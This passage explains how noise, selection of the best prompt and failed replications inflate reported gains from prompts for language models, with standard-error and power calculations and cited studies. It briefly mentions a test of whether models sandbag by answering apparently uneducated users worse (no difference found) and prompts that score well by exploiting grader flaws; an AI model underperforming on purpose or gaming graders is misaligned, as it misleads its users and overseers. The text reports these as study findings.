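The software used to run a model can also change its score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0 in six programs, and the model's GSM8K scores ranged from 73.3% to 84.8%. Ollama accounts for nearly all of that gap, since scores from the other five programs were within 1.2 points of each other. A tester who ran one prompt in Ollama and the other in one of those five could have mistaken a difference of about 11 points caused by the software for the effect of a prompt.

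Setting the temperature to 0 can make a comparison less precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a model that would otherwise have a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly always gets it right, and one with a 40% chance always gets it wrong. In Miller's example, where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions, and rerunning the same questions can't reduce that variance.

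### Sixty thousand attempts at programming tasks

When a model works as an agent, small differences between runs can grow over more steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model with two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The standard deviation, the typical distance between a run and the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

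One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 32.4% in its best, with identical settings. If a tester had got these two scores before and after adding a prompt that had no effect, they could have reported a relative gain of 12.5%.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any combination of model and harness, and increased it for most. It also changed average scores. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness, so a test at temperature 0 would have measured the prompt's effect on a much weaker agent.

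Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same first 93 tokens about a task in the Django web framework. One run then proposed to "search for" a piece of code, looked in a single file, and put its fix in the wrong place. The other proposed to "check" the source code, searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

None of the three models the study tested was a frontier model, and scores can vary less when a model solves nearly every task. But the study still gives a realistic idea of how noisy agent tests are. Chance alone can easily produce a two-point gain between single runs on SWE-bench Verified.

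### Changing nothing but the date

Many AI services insert the current date above the user's system prompt. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by giving nine open models the same questions with each date in 2024. They used a language model to check the questions and found none whose answer depends on the date. On multiple-choice tests, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points and reached 6.1. On GSM8K, where the models write out their reasoning, the gap reached 14 points.

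These figures are the ranges between the best and worst of about 365 dates, and a range grows with the number of results. Ten runs from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, while 365 span nearly six. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the range over the year was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation was about 0.5. Two tests on ordinary days will therefore usually differ by much less than these ranges.

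The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's service for a week, with reasoning off and the temperature at 0. They ran each test twice a day, and the two scores always matched, but scores differed between days by up to 4 points on GPQA. Someone who repeated the test several times in one afternoon would have concluded that it had no variance.

No date was consistently better. A date that raised one model's score above its yearly average raised another model's score no more often than chance would predict. The changes were mostly on questions where the model had low confidence. The date therefore acts as noise. Testers who control the full prompt can fix the date, and those who don't can run both prompts on the same days.

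For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the date with other influences, expressing each standard deviation as a percentage of the average score:

| What changed | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Date (one year) | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt (six versions) | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options (five orders) | 0.75% |
| Batch size (eight sizes) | 0.61% |
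| Numerical precision (three formats) | 0.52% |
| Type of graphics processor (three models) | 0.48% |

They conclude that the date matters more than batching, precision or hardware, but three or eight variants are too few to rank such similar figures with confidence. The second row is more useful for judging prompts. Switching among six system prompts, from an empty one to one that described the model as "highly intelligent and knowledgeable", moved the score no more than changing the date did.

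### Typos, personas and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered benchmark questions in ways that leave the right answer the same. They introduced typos and extra spaces, added stray punctuation at the beginning and end, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrased the text. For each kind of change, they compared the score on the original questions with the score on the worst version, and averaged the losses over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

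| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Stray punctuation and blank lines | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

The largest average loss was 21.6 points, for a small Llama model given questions with stray punctuation around them. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

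These losses are larger than typical noise because each comes from the worst of several versions. Typos also make a question harder to read, so part of the loss they cause is a real effect. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of wording from random sampling, because each version was run only once.

Even so, the results show why testing a single wording gives only weak evidence for a general claim such as "expert personas help". A tester could write three or four versions of the persona and the same number of the baseline. If only one version of the persona beats the baseline, the gain probably comes from that particular wording or from chance.

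### The standard error of a score

The standard error estimates how far a score is likely to be from the score the model would get over an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a test with *n* independent questions and a proportion *p* of correct answers, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The invented protocol's 155 correct answers out of 198 give a score of 78.3% with a standard error of 2.9 points. For the plain model's 70.2%, it is 3.3 points. If all we know is the two scores, the standard error of the difference between them is

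SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(3.3² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.4 points

The gain of 8.1 points is 1.85 times the standard error. If the protocol had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur with a probability of about 0.065. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured gain, here from about −0.5 to 16.7 points, so the protocol could be very useful or do nothing.

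The same calculation can quickly check published claims. Hejman's rewritten telecom policies added 12.5 points over 40 conversations. If the conversations are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points and the p-value is about 0.25. The rewrite may well have helped, but a gain of that size would often occur by chance.

### Comparing the prompts question by question

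The unpaired calculation doesn't account for the tester using the same questions for both prompts. A hard question is usually hard under either prompt, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when the tester compares results question by question. To do this, the tester counts the questions that the model got right only with the protocol and those it got right only without it.

Suppose the protocol gained 28 questions and lost 12, for a net gain of 16. The other 158 questions had the same result both times, so they don't help show which prompt is better. If the protocol had no effect, each of the 40 changed answers would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12, in either direction, would then be about 0.017. This calculation is McNemar's exact test.

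The paired standard error is

SE = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / *n*) / *n* = √(40 − 16²/198) / 198 ≈ 3.1 points

and the 95% confidence interval now runs from about 1.9 to 14.2 points. The two scores haven't changed, but the paired test uses more of the data and finds a significant gain. The result depends on the number of changed answers, though:

| Questions gained | Questions lost | Net gain | Exact p-value |
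|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 16 | 0.0001 |
| 28 | 12 | 16 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 34 | 16 | 0.10 |

Scores of 70.2% and 78.3% are compatible with all three rows, so anyone who reports a gain should publish the results for each question, or at least the two counts. When neither is available, Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score. For the invented test, the rule gives 3.3 points, compared with the true 3.1.

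### How many questions and how many runs

A test can also be too small to find a real gain. Its power is the probability that it will detect a gain of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, Miller's formula for the number of questions comes to

questions = 7.85 × *V* / gain²

where *V* is the variance of the difference between the two results on a question, the gain is a proportion (0.05 for five points), and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². In the invented test, one answer in five changed, so *V* is about 0.2. At that rate, a paired test needs about 630 questions to detect a five-point gain and nearly 4,000 to detect a two-point gain. With 198 questions, the smallest gain it would detect 80% of the time is about 8.8 points, slightly more than the gain the author reported.

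Running each prompt several times and averaging the results for each question lowers *V*. In an example with 198 questions and less stable answers, Miller calculates that collecting ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang finds that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. On HumanEval's 164 questions, a difference between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs, but only 2 to 4 points in a paired comparison of averages.

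If a tester treats ten runs of 198 questions as 1,980 independent answers, the formula for a single score gives a standard error of about 1 point. This is too small because the ten answers to each question are related. The right method is to average the ten answers to each question and treat each average as one observation.

For agents, Bjarnason and colleagues use a formula that counts whole runs of the benchmark:

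runs per prompt = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation between runs / gain)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, detecting a two-point gain takes 9 runs of each prompt, or 9,000 task attempts in total. A one-point gain takes 36 runs of each, while a ten-point gain may take only one. The formula accounts only for variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so a significant result shows that the prompt helps on those tasks, but not that it would help on another 500 of the same kind.

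Noise can be much larger when the test is a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Results typically varied more between identical runs of one combination than between the averages of the six combinations. When they compared agents using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that a reliable comparison would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent. Many people judge a new system prompt this way, by trying it two or three times on their own project.

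### What neither test covers

Both tests on the invented protocol account for randomness in the model's answers and in the choice of questions, even with only one run of each prompt. They don't correct for the author having tried ten drafts and published the best, so both p-values are too small.

The statistical tests also assume that only the prompt changed. If the company updated the model between the two runs, or the runs went through different services, any resulting difference in scores would look like an effect of the prompt. Alternating between the prompts, a few questions at a time, largely prevents this. A biased grader or a weak baseline shifts the measured gain in the same direction however many questions there are, so adding questions only makes the wrong result look more precise.

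The formulas also treat each question as independent, but several questions about one passage, or translations of one problem, contain less information than the same number of unrelated questions. When Miller corrected for this in results from Anthropic models, the standard error became 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, and about three times as large on DROP, a reading test.

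A p-value of 0.017 means that a useless protocol would produce a result at least this extreme 1.7% of the time, not that the protocol has a 98.3% chance of being useful.

### An effect that vanished: the LSAT experiment

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test, which consists of multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Each model answered under three conditions:

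- no system prompt, only the question and a short request for the answer;
- a system prompt with an expert persona ("a world-class LSAT instructor who has scored a perfect 180") and a five-step reasoning protocol;
- a system prompt that told the model to reply with only the letter of the answer.

One small open model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, seemed to respond strongly to the prompts on the 77-question April 2025 test, which is newer than any of the models' training data. It scored 53.2% without a system prompt, 59.7% with the persona and protocol, and 70.1% with the letter-only instruction (p = .010 for a difference among the three). Published alone, a 17-point gain from a one-line prompt would look like an excellent result.

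Ku then repeated the comparison on 1,037 questions from ten earlier tests. The same model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, with a p-value of .617. The order also changed, with the empty prompt now slightly ahead.

Chance is the most likely explanation for the first result. The 17-point gain amounts to 13 questions, and the unpaired standard error on a test of that size is nearly 8 points. If the prompts had no effect on any of the eight models Ku tested, the probability that at least one of eight independent tests would give a p-value of .010 or less is about 8%. The prompts could have a real effect only on the newer test, but nothing about its questions suggests this.

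### "No effect found" and "shown to be negligible"

A p-value of .617 doesn't prove that the prompts make no difference, because a small or noisy test can give a high p-value even when there is a real effect. To show that a difference is negligible, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the chosen margin.

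Ku compared three pairs of prompts on all the questions, on logical reasoning and on reading comprehension, which made nine comparisons for each model. The chosen margin was two percentage points. GPT-5 passed all nine comparisons. Ku's summary also lists nine passes for Claude Opus 4, but the detailed results show eight. The two small models passed none, even though their average scores under the three prompts were within 1.5 points of each other.

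Another experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. Ku shuffled the order of the answer options in the 1,037 questions and counted the results that changed. The intervals here follow from those counts:

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right only in the original order | 3 | 130 |
| Right only in the shuffled order | 2 | 129 |
| Net change | −0.1 points | −0.1 points |
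| 90% confidence interval | −0.5 to 0.3 | −2.6 to 2.5 |
| Equivalent within 2 points? | Yes | No |

Each model had a net loss of one question. For GPT-5, only five results changed, so a true difference of two points is very unlikely. For the small model, 259 results changed, and with that much noise, a true loss or gain of slightly over two points could easily produce a net change of one question. Even if the true difference were zero, a tester would need about 5,400 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence for this model.

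The large set of questions could detect a real effect in GPT-5. When Ku switched off the model's reasoning, it missed 38 questions it had answered correctly with reasoning on and correctly answered 3 it had missed. Chance can't plausibly explain that drop of 3.4 points. The persona, the protocol and the letter-only instruction produced no comparable change.

A test for equivalence within two points is easy to pass when scores are already near 100%. GPT-5 scored 98.8% without a system prompt, so a prompt could have raised its score by at most 1.2 points, and the test could have failed only if a prompt had lowered the score. Ku concludes that prompt design is not a way to improve reasoning models' performance on the LSAT. The evidence supports that for the strongest of the 2025 models in the study, which had almost no room to improve, but it doesn't show whether the same prompts would help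 on harder questions.

Two points is also a wide margin for a model that makes so few mistakes. On the 633 logical reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% without a system prompt to 97.5% with the persona and protocol, or from about 6 mistakes to 16. The p-value for the three prompts was .009, but this was one of 16 such tests across two sections and eight models, so this too may be chance. If the drop is real, the protocol more than doubled the model's mistakes while changing its score by less than the two points that Ku had defined as negligible.

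## Picking the best of many prompts

The published version of the invented protocol was the highest-scoring of ten drafts, each tried once on the same 198 questions. A draft's score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, and the highest of ten scores usually reflects some good luck. The winning draft will therefore tend to score lower in a second test, even if the author made no mistakes. Statisticians call the upward bias in the first score a selection effect, or the winner's curse.

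### Ten equally good drafts

Suppose that all ten drafts are equally good and that the run-to-run standard deviation is 2.3 percentage points, which is roughly what the invented test implies. If the 40 answers that differed between the baseline and the protocol all changed by chance, the difference between the two runs' scores has a variance of 40. Each run contributes half of that, so a single run's score has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 questions.

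If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true level, which is 1.54 × 2.3 ≈ 3.5 points.

| Drafts tried | Standard deviations above the true level | Expected excess of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.8 points |

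The excess grows slowly with the number of drafts but in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. Using a quarter as many questions doubles the standard deviation and therefore the excess.

In the invented test, 3.5 points is about 7 questions. If the drafts were equally good, the author should expect about 9 of the 16 extra correct answers to remain in a new test, a gain of 4.6 points instead of 8.1. The evidence that the protocol works at all is also weaker, because the best of ten useless drafts would beat the baseline by 16 or more questions about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.8% for one useless draft chosen in advance.

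Real drafts usually differ in quality, so the winner is probably better than the average draft, though by less than it seems. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula that animal breeders use for the same problem. If *s* is the standard deviation of the drafts' true levels and *e* is that of the noise, then

real share of the winner's lead over the average draft = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

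With *s* = 1 point and *e* = 2.3 points, the real share is 16%. The best of ten drafts would score about 3.9 points above the average draft, but only 0.6 points of that lead would be real. It still makes sense to use the highest-scoring draft, but it is a mistake to report the score that got it chosen.

### Other ways to select a result

Authors can easily lose count of their drafts. Someone who changes a sentence, reruns the test and keeps the change if the score rises may not think of each version as a separate try, but this affects the score in the same way as writing many prompts and picking the best.

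Selection can also happen with a single prompt, if the tester reports only the best model or the best group of questions. Suppose a tester tries a useless prompt on four models and divides the 198 questions into five subjects of about 40 each. If one answer in five changes, the gain on 40 questions has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The highest of the 20 gains would average about 13 points, and the tester could claim that the prompt makes one model much better at chemistry.

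Stopping when the score looks good has a similar effect. A tester who checks the p-value after every 40 questions, up to 200, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 gives a useless prompt five chances to pass. This raises the probability of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. To readers, the result would look like an ordinary test of 80 or 120 questions.

Tuning a prompt on the test questions adds a systematic bias to the score. On a 200-question test, an author who reads the model's mistakes and adds a line to the prompt to prevent each one might get the model to answer five more questions correctly on every run. That raises the score by 2.5 points, even though the added lines may not help with new questions.

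Prompts need test questions separate from those used to choose them, even though writing a prompt doesn't train the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that separate questions keep the choice of prompt from biasing the reported score.

### EmotionPrompt: the best of eleven phrases

The best-known result based on picking the best prompt is the 115% relative improvement that Li and colleagues reported in 2023 for emotional phrases. That figure matches the gains from using the best of 11 phrases for each task, which they picked after seeing the scores. They also published the averages over all 11 phrases.

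*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) recalculated the gain from the published scores. Averaged over all the phrases, the gain was 4.42% on the BIG-Bench tasks and 2.58% across all the benchmarks. The paper also retested the phrases on newer models.

The 4.42% figure is for the prompts that people wrote. On the machine-written prompts, the average phrase raised the score from 2.39 to 5.20, which is a relative gain of 118% but an absolute gain of less than three points.

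The original paper's other headline result was an 8% improvement on Instruction Induction, a set of simpler tasks. Li and colleagues got that figure by averaging four gains with the best phrases. With the average phrase, this result also falls, to a mean gain of 2.2%.

Choosing a different phrase for each task could be sensible, since "This is very important to my career" was the best phrase on Instruction Induction but did poorly on BIG-Bench. But a user would have to choose the phrase on one set of questions and then apply it to others, whereas Li and colleagues used the same results to pick the best phrases and to report their scores.

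### What optimising programs record and what they achieve

Automatic prompt optimizers repeatedly propose a new version of a prompt, test it, and keep it if it scores higher. Zeng and colleagues, whose audit traced the largest reported gains to grader shortcuts, also measured how well this selection step works when the improvements are small.

The researchers retested the successive prompt versions that SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA had produced on 18 Terminal-Bench tasks. The programs had scored each version with one attempt per task, and the researchers aimed for eight. By the programs' own scores, the prompts had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. In the retest, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Each task is worth 5.6 points, so the recorded gains amounted to one or two tasks passed by luck. The retest used the same tasks, so the drop can't be explained by harder questions.

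Zeng and colleagues then studied the choice between versions separately. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt 11 Terminal-Bench tasks with each of 100 skills. Several selection rules saw only the first one or two attempts, and the researchers used the remaining attempts to estimate which skills were really better:

| Selection rule | Chose the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% |
| Success on one attempt | 49.7% |
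| SkillOpt-Lite's or GEPA's own rule, two attempts | 48.6% |
| Model judges that read the whole attempt | 45.4–49.0% |

This is a hard test for any selection rule, because each choice depended on one or two pass-or-fail attempts at a single task. Optimising programs normally add up results over a whole set of tasks, and a tester with 198 questions has much more evidence. The researchers also estimated that 62% of the skills accepted after one attempt were worse than the baseline, compared with 31% of the whole pool, but that estimate is too uncertain to show that selection did harm.

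Some of the skills really were better than others. Zeng and colleagues tested another 100 skills 16 times each on ten tasks that weren't used to write them. A randomly chosen skill gave an average success rate of 49.2%, and choosing the best skill for each task gave 61.8%. They did the same calculation for simulated skills that were all equally good, and got 58.4%. So about nine points of the apparent improvement came from a selection effect and 3.4 from real differences between the skills.

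The best single skill averaged 57.5% over the ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average skill. But 57.5% is the highest of 100 scores, so chance could account for much of the lead.

More testing improved selection. When SkillOpt-Lite validated each version 16 times and averaged the results, instead of validating it once, the mean final score over 16 runs rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. With a single validation, a mediocre version sometimes scored 80% by luck, and better versions that came later couldn't beat that score.

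Readers of published comparisons usually can't tell how much luck was involved. None of the 178 results in the full survey by Zeng and colleagues has an error bar, and for 152 of them the papers don't give the number of runs. Where there was a rival method, the new one led by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, reliably detecting a true lead of that size would take about 23 runs of each method. With one run each, the best of four methods scored highest only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

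### The case for prompt optimisers

Careful papers about these programs report scores on questions that weren't used to select the prompt. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the program of that name, gives final results on separate test questions and plots how far they differ from the best validation scores.

Hu and Tang ran GEPA with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and scored the resulting prompts on 600 held-out questions, meaning questions that had played no part in writing or choosing the prompt. When GEPA selected prompts with only 16 validation questions, its own scores greatly overstated the gains:

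| Task | Gain on GEPA's 16 questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation questions, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. The 19-point gain on TREC is real, so a prompt with an inflated score can still be useful. The starting prompt also matters. When GEPA started from an already good prompt, the reported gains were 25 points on both sorting tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

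Testing on held-out questions doesn't correct for a faulty grader or a weak baseline. A prompt that exploits flaws in the grader does so on new questions too.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies of programs that revise the whole harness had two flaws: they tuned the harness on the same benchmarks they used for the final score, and they didn't compare the result with simply making more attempts. The researchers divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final score. On those 34 tasks, the average success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini was 63.2% with both the original harness and the revised one. With so few tasks and only two runs, the experiment could have missed a real gain of a few points.

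The comparison with extra attempts used all 89 tasks and gave every method five rounds. The models scored 68.2% on average with one attempt in the original harness. When they made five attempts and picked the one they judged best, they scored 72.3%. With the revised harness, they scored 67.4%.

Wang and colleagues also found that revision worked well on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could refine only its approach to a game, and 77.5 when it could also revise its harness, with the same limit on actions. The revisions included new tools and stored notes, so the gain is not evidence that changing the system prompt alone would help. Tuning on the test is legitimate here because the aim was to do well at each game, not to find a harness that would work on others.

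### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Luck and tuning to particular questions | More questions, or less precise results |
| Fresh run of the winner on the same questions | Luck in the model's answers | One more run of each prompt |
| Plan fixed in advance | Unreported choices of model, subset or stopping point | Less freedom to change the test midway |
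| Correction for the number of tries | Too many false positives | About 70% more questions for ten drafts |

Testing on held-out questions is the best remedy, but when questions are limited, holding some out makes small gains harder to detect. The invented protocol's author could have used 99 of the questions to choose a draft and the other 99 to test it. That would have removed the bias, but the smallest gain the test would detect 80% of the time would have risen from 8.8 points to about 12.5.

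The held-out questions also have to be different enough from the ones used for tuning. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks to improve the prompts, 24 to choose among them and 500 for the final test. It kept questions based on the same article in one group, so that a prompt couldn't score higher by including advice about a topic that was also in the test. An author who sees the final result, revises the prompt and tests it again needs another set of questions.

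*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make better use of a limited supply of test questions. After the search for prompts ends, the tester fixes a shortlist and runs every prompt on it on a separate pool of questions. The tester then splits the pool many times, each time using one part to favour the prompts that score well and the other to measure how well that choice performs. The average across splits estimates how well this way of choosing works, not how good one particular winner is. The method takes more model runs than testing a single prompt, because the model has to answer the whole pool with every prompt on the shortlist.

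Rerunning the old questions takes the least work of the remedies, at 198 answers per prompt in the invented test, but it doesn't show whether the author tuned the prompt to those questions. The tester should rerun the baseline too, because authors are more likely to publish a gain when the baseline scored low by chance.

Retesting on even a small number of new questions can correct a badly inflated claim. Hu and Tang scored the starting and improved prompts on 64 new questions, using a tenth of the resources that the search took. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. A tester would still need a few hundred questions to measure a gain of a few points.

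A plan fixed in advance takes almost no effort to write. It should state how many drafts the author will try, which models and questions will count, when testing will stop and how the author will analyse the results. One of Hu and Tang's own findings did not hold up under such a plan. In their exploratory runs, repeated selection with few questions seemed to make a small model worse at sorting bank messages. They then wrote down a plan and repeated the experiment with eight new runs and new held-out questions. This time the model ended only 0.6 points below its starting level, which is within the noise.

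The simplest correction for multiple tries is to multiply the p-value by the number of drafts. For the invented protocol, this raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.17, which is no longer significant. The correction is somewhat too strict here because all ten drafts share the same baseline run. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain under the stricter threshold, the author would need nearly 1,100 questions instead of about 630. The correction also doesn't make the reported gain any less inflated, and it works only if the author counted every draft.

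A stricter rule for accepting prompts during the search can make the final prompt worse. When Hu and Tang accepted a new prompt only if it beat the old one by a statistically significant margin, they missed real improvements of 7.4 and 12.3 points in how well two models sorted questions by type. Each decision used only 16 questions, so many good prompts couldn't pass. Researchers can keep whichever draft scores highest while they are still writing the prompt, as long as they take the published score from a separate test.

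## Replication attempts on other models and newer versions

Suppose the invented protocol's author retests the winning draft on new questions and still finds a gain. Any mistake in the author's code or grader probably affected that test too. Other people can catch such mistakes with a replication, a new experiment that tests the same claim with new data. People also use "replication" to mean rerunning the original code or trying the prompt on another model, and a failure means something different in each of these three cases.

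### Three ways to repeat an experiment

| Check | What stays the same | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the original code | Prompt, questions, grader and model | The first result was luck, the author left out a setting, or the company has changed the model |
| New experiment on the same model | Prompt and model | The gain was luck, or it depended on the original questions, grader or baseline |
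| Test on another model | Prompt, and often the questions | The gain doesn't extend to that model, but the original result may still be correct |

A successful rerun is the weakest support for a claim because it repeats any faults in the original design. Rerunning the MIT coursework experiment with the same retries and lenient GPT-4 grader would probably have produced another near-perfect score.

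A rerun can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the prompt. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, repeated part of an earlier study of programming prompts. For GPT-4o, they used three of the original prompts and compared the share of 195 Python tasks that the model solved in each study:

| Prompt | Original study | Repeat |
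|---|---|---|
| Task only | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| Task with two solved examples | 51.6% | 43.6% |
| Task with an instruction to think step by step | 47.2% | 41.0% |

The scores fell by 6.5 points on average, for unknown reasons. Rudyk and colleagues mention that they tested different Mistral models and left out one successful technique, but neither change could have lowered GPT-4o's score on the same tasks with the same prompt. Possible causes are the reseller they used to access the model (OpenRouter), their 1,024-token limit on answers, and an update to the model.

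The solved examples still helped slightly, by 1.3 points compared with 3.9 in the original. But if a tester had run only the prompt with examples and compared its 43.6% with the published baseline of 47.7%, the examples would have seemed to lower the score by about four points. A replication therefore needs its own baseline, run at the same time on the same service.

### When a failure to replicate is only bad luck

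A small replication often misses a real effect. Suppose the invented protocol's true gain is 4.6 points, which is what would remain of the published 8.1 if the ten drafts were equally good. A second tester tries it on 198 new questions, and it again changes one answer in five. The standard error is then about 3.2 points, so the replication has only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant gain.

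A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the 4.6-point gain needs about 740 questions. With fewer questions, the useful result is the confidence interval. If the replication finds a one-point gain with an interval from −5 to 7, the interval includes both zero and 4.6, so the tester has not shown that the protocol is useless.

### Five techniques on the models of 2024

The broadest early attempt to retest popular prompts dates from June 2024. Vaugrante and colleagues hand-picked 150 error-free tasks from each of five reasoning benchmarks and ran all 750 on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3. A program and GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers double-checked the marks by hand.

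| Technique | What it adds to the task | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | 0% |
| Expert prompting | An expert role | +1% |
| Emotional phrases | For example, that the task matters to the user's career | +1% |
| Sandbagging test | A biography of a very educated or very uneducated user | −1% for both |
| Re-reading | The task a second time | Significant gain in the Llama 3 models only |

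The sandbagging test used user biographies to check earlier reports that models give worse answers to users who seem uneducated. Vaugrante and colleagues found no difference between the answers given to users who seemed educated and those who seemed uneducated.

The average for "think step by step" is fairly precise because it compares 4,500 answers with the phrase and 4,500 without. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval is roughly two points on either side. A small gain is therefore possible, but not one close to the 61 points that Kojima and colleagues saw on MultiArith in 2022. The results for single models and benchmarks are much noisier. The larger Llama 3 model scored 11.3 points lower on StrategyQA with the phrase. That drop is statistically significant on its own, but one or two of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark would reach significance by chance.

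The gain that Kojima and colleagues found was real, but it didn't carry over to newer models. They tested older models that tended to answer at once, and by 2024 many models wrote out their steps without being told to. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the phrase and 931 with it, but its accuracy was virtually the same. Vaugrante and colleagues think the phrase would have helped models of GPT-3's generation.

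The test of expert prompts also differs from the original. In the original 2023 paper, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and GPT-4, as the judge, more often chose those written with an expert role. Vaugrante and colleagues measured accuracy instead. Both results can be correct if the role makes answers sound better without making them more accurate.

Re-reading comes closest to a failed replication on the same model, because both studies tested GPT-3.5. However, the original average gain was only 2.7 points. If GPT-3.5 gets about 70% of the 750 tasks right, the unpaired test that Vaugrante and colleagues used has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it would usually miss a gain that small. The Llama 3 gains are more convincing, because even the weaker one has a p-value of about 0.0003, which remains significant after correcting for all the techniques and models in the study.

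The paper's title refers to a looming replication crisis. The paper's strongest evidence for one is the recalculated gain from emotional phrases, because the original study's figures didn't support its headline claim. Most of the other failed replications show that a technique had stopped helping, or that the researchers had measured something else.

### The GeoGuessr prompt

Some prompts became popular without a controlled test. In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that OpenAI's o3 could often tell where a photograph was taken, even from an ordinary stretch of beach. She used a long prompt that set up the task as a round of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a picture. Whenever o3 got a place wrong, she asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the answer to the prompt. Many people tried it, saw good guesses and credited the prompt.

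The following year, Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, compared it with a basic prompt on 200 photographs from public collections:

| | Basic prompt | GeoGuessr prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 83 km | 102 km |
| Guesses within 25 km | 58 | 59 |
| Guesses within 100 km | 109 | 99 |
| Guesses within 500 km | 176 | 172 |

The test took about six hours and cost $15. It is good evidence against a large improvement, because the long prompt wasn't clearly ahead on any measure. It doesn't show that the prompt did harm, because the biggest gap, ten photographs in the number located within 100 km, is five percentage points, and the standard error for a test of this size is about 3.5. A reader objected that some of the photographs may have been in o3's training data, but that would probably have helped o3 under both prompts.

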